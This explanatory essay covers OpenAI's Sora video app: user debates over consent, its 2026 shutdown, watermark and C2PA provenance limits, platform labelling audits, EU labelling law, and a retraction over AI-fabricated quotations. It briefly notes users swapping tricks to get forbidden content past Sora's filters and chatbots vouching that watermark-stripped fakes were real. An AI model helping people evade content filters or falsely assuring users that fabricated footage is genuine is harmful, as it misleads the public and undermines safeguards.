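Companies and celebrities did most of the public arguing about consent. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) examines what ordinary users wrote under Sora videos. The team collected 254 comments on 41 videos that each had at least ten comments, leaving out very short remarks, and stopped when new comments no longer added anything. Two researchers labelled the ideas in the comments and grouped them into four themes, which were how users judged a clip's realism, how viewers became creators, how hard it was to tell what was real, and how users argued over the platform's rules.

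Some commenters acted as unofficial moderators. One wrote, "Stop using celebrity faces without consent." Another said it "feels wrong to make people say things they never said", and a third told a video's maker that this was no way to respect the deceased. Others shared tricks for getting forbidden material past the filters, or complained that OpenAI blocked innocent videos without explaining why. Many of these complaints were about secrecy and inconsistency, and Shen and colleagues concluded that many users did not object to moderation itself.

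The study is good evidence that objections to unauthorized deepfakes also came from people who enjoyed using the app. It is weak evidence of how common those objections were, because the researchers did not report how many comments expressed each view. The 41 videos must have had at least 410 comments, so the team left out more than a third. They read only public comments in English from the app's first months, and viewers who don't comment may think differently from those who do. Several commenters suspected that others were bots, and Shen and colleagues did not describe any check that the commenters were human.

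### Closure

On 24 March 2026, a day after the date of its note about consent for photos, OpenAI announced that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app", as OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reported. The Disney agreement, then barely three months old, was also ending. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April, and on 24 September it shut the programming interface that had let other companies build Sora into their own software.

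OpenAI's notice to users, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, gave no specific reason for shutting Sora down. A spokesperson told Axios that the research team would keep simulating the physical world to help robots with practical tasks (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Axios pointed to a shortage of computing power across the industry. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to use its computers for coding tools and business customers. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was moving resources to more profitable investments.

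Outside estimates of Sora's finances fit these explanations. By those estimates, its worldwide users peaked at around a million and then fell to fewer than 500,000, while the app cost about $1 million a day to run. If both figures are roughly right, each remaining user cost OpenAI at least $2 a day, or $60 a month. None of these accounts lists the disputes over likeness as a reason for the closure, though the blocked prompts that followed the disputes may have driven some users away.

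OpenAI told users to export their videos and said it would eventually delete all data associated with their use of Sora. That should include the face and voice recordings used to make their cameos. The deletion would not remove copies of videos that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

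## October 2025 to late 2026: labels, watermarks and trust in the publisher

OpenAI expected Sora 2's filters to miss some deceptive videos, because whether a clip deceives anyone often depends on context. In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI therefore also relied on provenance, the record of where a piece of media came from and how it was later changed.

*OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) describes a test of the app's filters two weeks after launch. Analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, took 20 recent claims from its database, leaving out any about named public officials, whom Sora was not supposed to depict. They typed each claim as a plain statement and tried up to two rewordings if that produced no video. Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.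 Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter reading out the false claim.

With only twenty claims, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 56 and 94 percent, even if the claims were a random selection. The test also measured what Sora would make, not whether people would believe it. And a filter can't easily detect a false story that is only days old. One prompt described pro-Russian Ukrainians derailing a train carrying Western aid, which could also be a scene from a thriller. OpenAI could have refused to generate realistic news broadcasts, which would have stopped most of these videos but also blocked some satire. Instead, it let users make them and relied on viewers being able to find out where they came from.

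### What each signal could prove

The visible watermark was a small cloud with cartoon eyes, next to the word "Sora", that moved around the frame. Viewers could see it without any software, but they had to know what Sora was to understand it. Because a logo is part of the picture, anyone could add one to genuine footage to make it look fake, for example to protect a politician caught on camera.

C2PA metadata is much harder to forge. The software that saves a video computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, attaches a statement of origin, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the video or the statement. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) examined a Sora clip whose metadata included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".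 A valid OpenAI signature is strong evidence that a clip came from OpenAI. But the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore stressed that C2PA is a register of provenance and cannot detect AI. It only helps with files whose makers chose to register them.

OpenAI also kept its own reverse-image and audio search tools, which it said could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", though the system card gives no error rate. These tools could work on a clip that had lost its logo and metadata, but only OpenAI could run them, so a journalist with a suspicious video would have to ask the company. If the tools work by comparing clips with stored Sora videos, they may stop working once OpenAI deletes its Sora data, as it promised to do after closing the product.

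### From download to repost

One of NewsGuard's 16 videos illustrated a false story that Delta Air Lines had removed a passenger for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. Viewers who see such a clip in the Sora feed know it is artificial because everything there is, but a downloaded copy lacks that context.

Ordinary users' downloads carried the moving logo. But The Washington Post reported that subscribers to the "pro" plan could download some videos without it, and that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata. OpenAI said at launch that "all outputs" carried a visible watermark, but in its safety note of March 2026 it said only that "many outputs" did.

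The metadata was also less dependable than OpenAI claimed. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, published on the forum LessWrong by a user who had tested their own downloads, disputed the company's statement that every video had it. The Post did find metadata on its clip. They could both be right, because *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos made by OpenAI's own Sora tool*, from The Decoder, reported that whether a clip kept the metadata depended on how the user saved it.

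Someone who wants to hide the clip's origin can then remove the logo. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported in October 2025 that half a dozen websites would do this. Its reporter tried three, and each took seconds. NewsGuard's analysts used another free tool, which took about four minutes and left some blurring where the logo had been. Neither outlet measured how many people used these sites. But Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, pointed 404 Media to an AI clip without a watermark in which a woman on the subway proposes to a stranger. One copy had almost five million likes on TikTok.

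The metadata can disappear even if everyone is honest. Social platforms often delete or corrupt it when they convert uploaded videos into their own formats. If someone films the airline clip off a screen and posts the recording, the new file has none of the original's metadata. The logo would still be visible unless someone had already removed it, and OpenAI's search tools might still recognize the picture. But ordinary viewers can't use those tools and may have only the picture and the caption to judge by.

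OpenAI has since tried to make the provenance signals on its still images more durable. Its *Advancing content provenance* describes combining C2PA metadata with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. The watermark is part of the image itself, so it is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot, but it carries less information.

Even a visible watermark that stays on a video may not help much. NewsGuard found three Sora videos, all still watermarked, that had spread as supposed evidence of police detaining and pepper-spraying antifa protesters. They drew millions of views, and many users appeared to believe them.

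OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, told NewsGuard that the company prohibits misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud and takes action when it detects misuse. He listed the watermark, the metadata and the search tools as ways to identify a downloaded video, but did not address how easily people could remove the watermark. OpenAI did not respond to 404 Media or the Post. Hany Farid, the Berkeley deepfake researcher, thought OpenAI was fairly good at using such safeguards, but expected somebody else to release a model without them. He and Tobac wanted companies to keep using watermarks, which Tobac called "the bare minimum". That seems right, because many people who repost a video aren't trying to deceive anyone and won't bother to remove a logo.

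### What platforms did with the labels

The Post's reporters uploaded the same Sora clip to eight large social platforms, using the default settings and without trying to hide its origin. None of the eight kept the metadata or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. Google and Meta, which own several of these platforms, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind C2PA.

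Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger audit the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. OpenAI's files were labelled much more often than average. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of them, according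 to *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Platforms can evidently read these signals when they choose to, and some had started within five months of the Post's test.

These results also show why a missing label is poor evidence that a clip is real. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clips in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels a third of those and never labels a real clip by mistake. Of the 967 unlabeled clips, 67 are AI-generated, so a missing label lowers the chance that a clip is AI-generated only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. When someone posts a clip to deceive, the missing label is even weaker evidence, because that person has probably removed the signals.

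Viewers who find no label on a video may ask a chatbot about it. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots for NewsGuard on 20 Sora videos of false claims, with and without their watermarks. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, which made 40 prompts per chatbot for each version.

| Chatbot | Failed with the watermark | Failed without it |
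|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 0% | 78% |

These rates count refusals to answer as failures, so not every failure was a false assurance. But all three chatbots wrongly identified the airline clip as real once its watermark had been removed, and Grok attributed a different video, which still had its watermark, to a nonexistent broadcaster called "Sora News". Felix acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. OpenAI had not connected ChatGPT, which people were likely to ask about Sora videos, to the tool that it said could recognize them.

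### The European Union's labelling rules

Labelling was mostly voluntary until 2 August 2026, when the transparency rules of the AI Act made it a legal duty in the European Union. The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires "providers", the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark the output in a form that software can read and detect. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. "Deployers", the businesses and other bodies that use the systems, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.

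The act defines deepfakes more broadly than most people do. Its definition covers realistic fake places, objects and events as well as people, so the airline clip could count even if the passenger was invented. A deployer has to make the disclosure clear by the time someone first sees the video, and can't rely only on metadata that viewers need special software to read. A more discreet notice is enough for an obviously satirical or fictional work.

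The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media are not deployers. An advertising agency that made the airline clip would have to label it, as would someone who regularly earned money from such videos, but a man who made it for fun would not. Providers still have to put a machine-readable mark in his video, but a platform that merely hosts it seems to be neither a provider nor a deployer under these definitions. This gap is serious because the Post's test found the metadata missing after every upload, though other EU laws may cover platforms. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make such information "conspicuously available".

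Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. This grace period did not apply to deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes. Nobody has to label content made before August. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Sora never came under the marking duty because OpenAI shut down the last of it in September, during the grace period.

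Mike Masnick objected to the whole approach in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He argued that the fear of deepfakes was overhyped and that people have rightly called out most AI-altered content. The more common problem, he said, is that people caught on video claim the footage is a deepfake, usually without success. He complained that a mark shows only whether someone used AI, not how, and he expected people hostile to all AI use to turn the marks against those who use it reasonably.

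Masnick's last point is strongest for watermarks in text, his main subject. A writer who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph could get the same mark as one who asks for a whole essay. The act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but Masnick thought that at least one company was marking more text than the law required. With video, the difference between a little help and complete fabrication is usually larger and easier to see. His claim that people have caught most fakes is hard to reconcile with the pepper-spray videos, or with experiments in which viewers correctly identified only about three clips in five. The claim is also hard to test, because fakes that nobody catches aren't counted.

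In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the European Commission justifies the rule by arguing that people increasingly can't tell AI content from the real thing, which makes fraud, impersonation and misinformation easier. Knowing a clip's origin should help them decide how far to trust it. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the March audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously", and that consistent labelling needs coordination. Marking videos is of little use unless most AI tools do it and platforms read the marks, so a legal duty on one side makes the other side's work more worthwhile. This is a good reason for the rule, but the rule won't do much about people who set out to deceive, because they can choose a tool that ignores the law.

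### Trust in the publisher

A news agency can sign its genuine footage just as OpenAI signed its artificial clips. The signed metadata shows that the agency issued the footage, but viewers still have to decide whether the agency is honest. Platforms that strip metadata also remove a way for honest publishers to identify their work. Edwards argued in 2025 that the credibility of the source would become the main thing viewers could rely on, and the record of labelling since then mostly supports him.

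Ars Technica then damaged its own credibility. In February 2026 it retracted an article, not about video, that contained quotations fabricated by AI. The site's editor called this a serious failure and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Ars dismissed Edwards, who co-wrote the article, over the quotations.

Readers who followed Edwards's advice would have had little reason to doubt those quotations before the retraction, since they appeared in an established publication with editors and a reputation to protect. The aftermath fits the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote's view that professions keep their records trustworthy by punishing people who break the rules. But punishment comes after publication, so although a publisher's good reputation makes an article more likely to be accurate, any given sentence in it may still be wrong.

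The EU's rules also depend on trust in the publisher. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Checking the spelling doesn't count as review. The exemption is sensible for a newsroom that reviews its text properly, but readers get no warning when an editor misses something.

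The retraction is a reason to check the earlier video coverage. It shows that fabricated quotations could get past Ars's editors in 2026, but it is not evidence that any appeared in the articles on Sora or Veo 3. The editor's review offers only limited reassurance about those articles, because it covered recent work and Ars was examining itself. Readers can check much of the coverage without relying on Edwards. Tyler Perry's remarks came from an interview in the Hollywood Reporter, and OpenAI published Sora's clips and technical report. Edwards's argument about trusting sources can be judged on its reasoning. Quotations and test results that appear only in his articles should be confirmed elsewhere before anyone relies on them.
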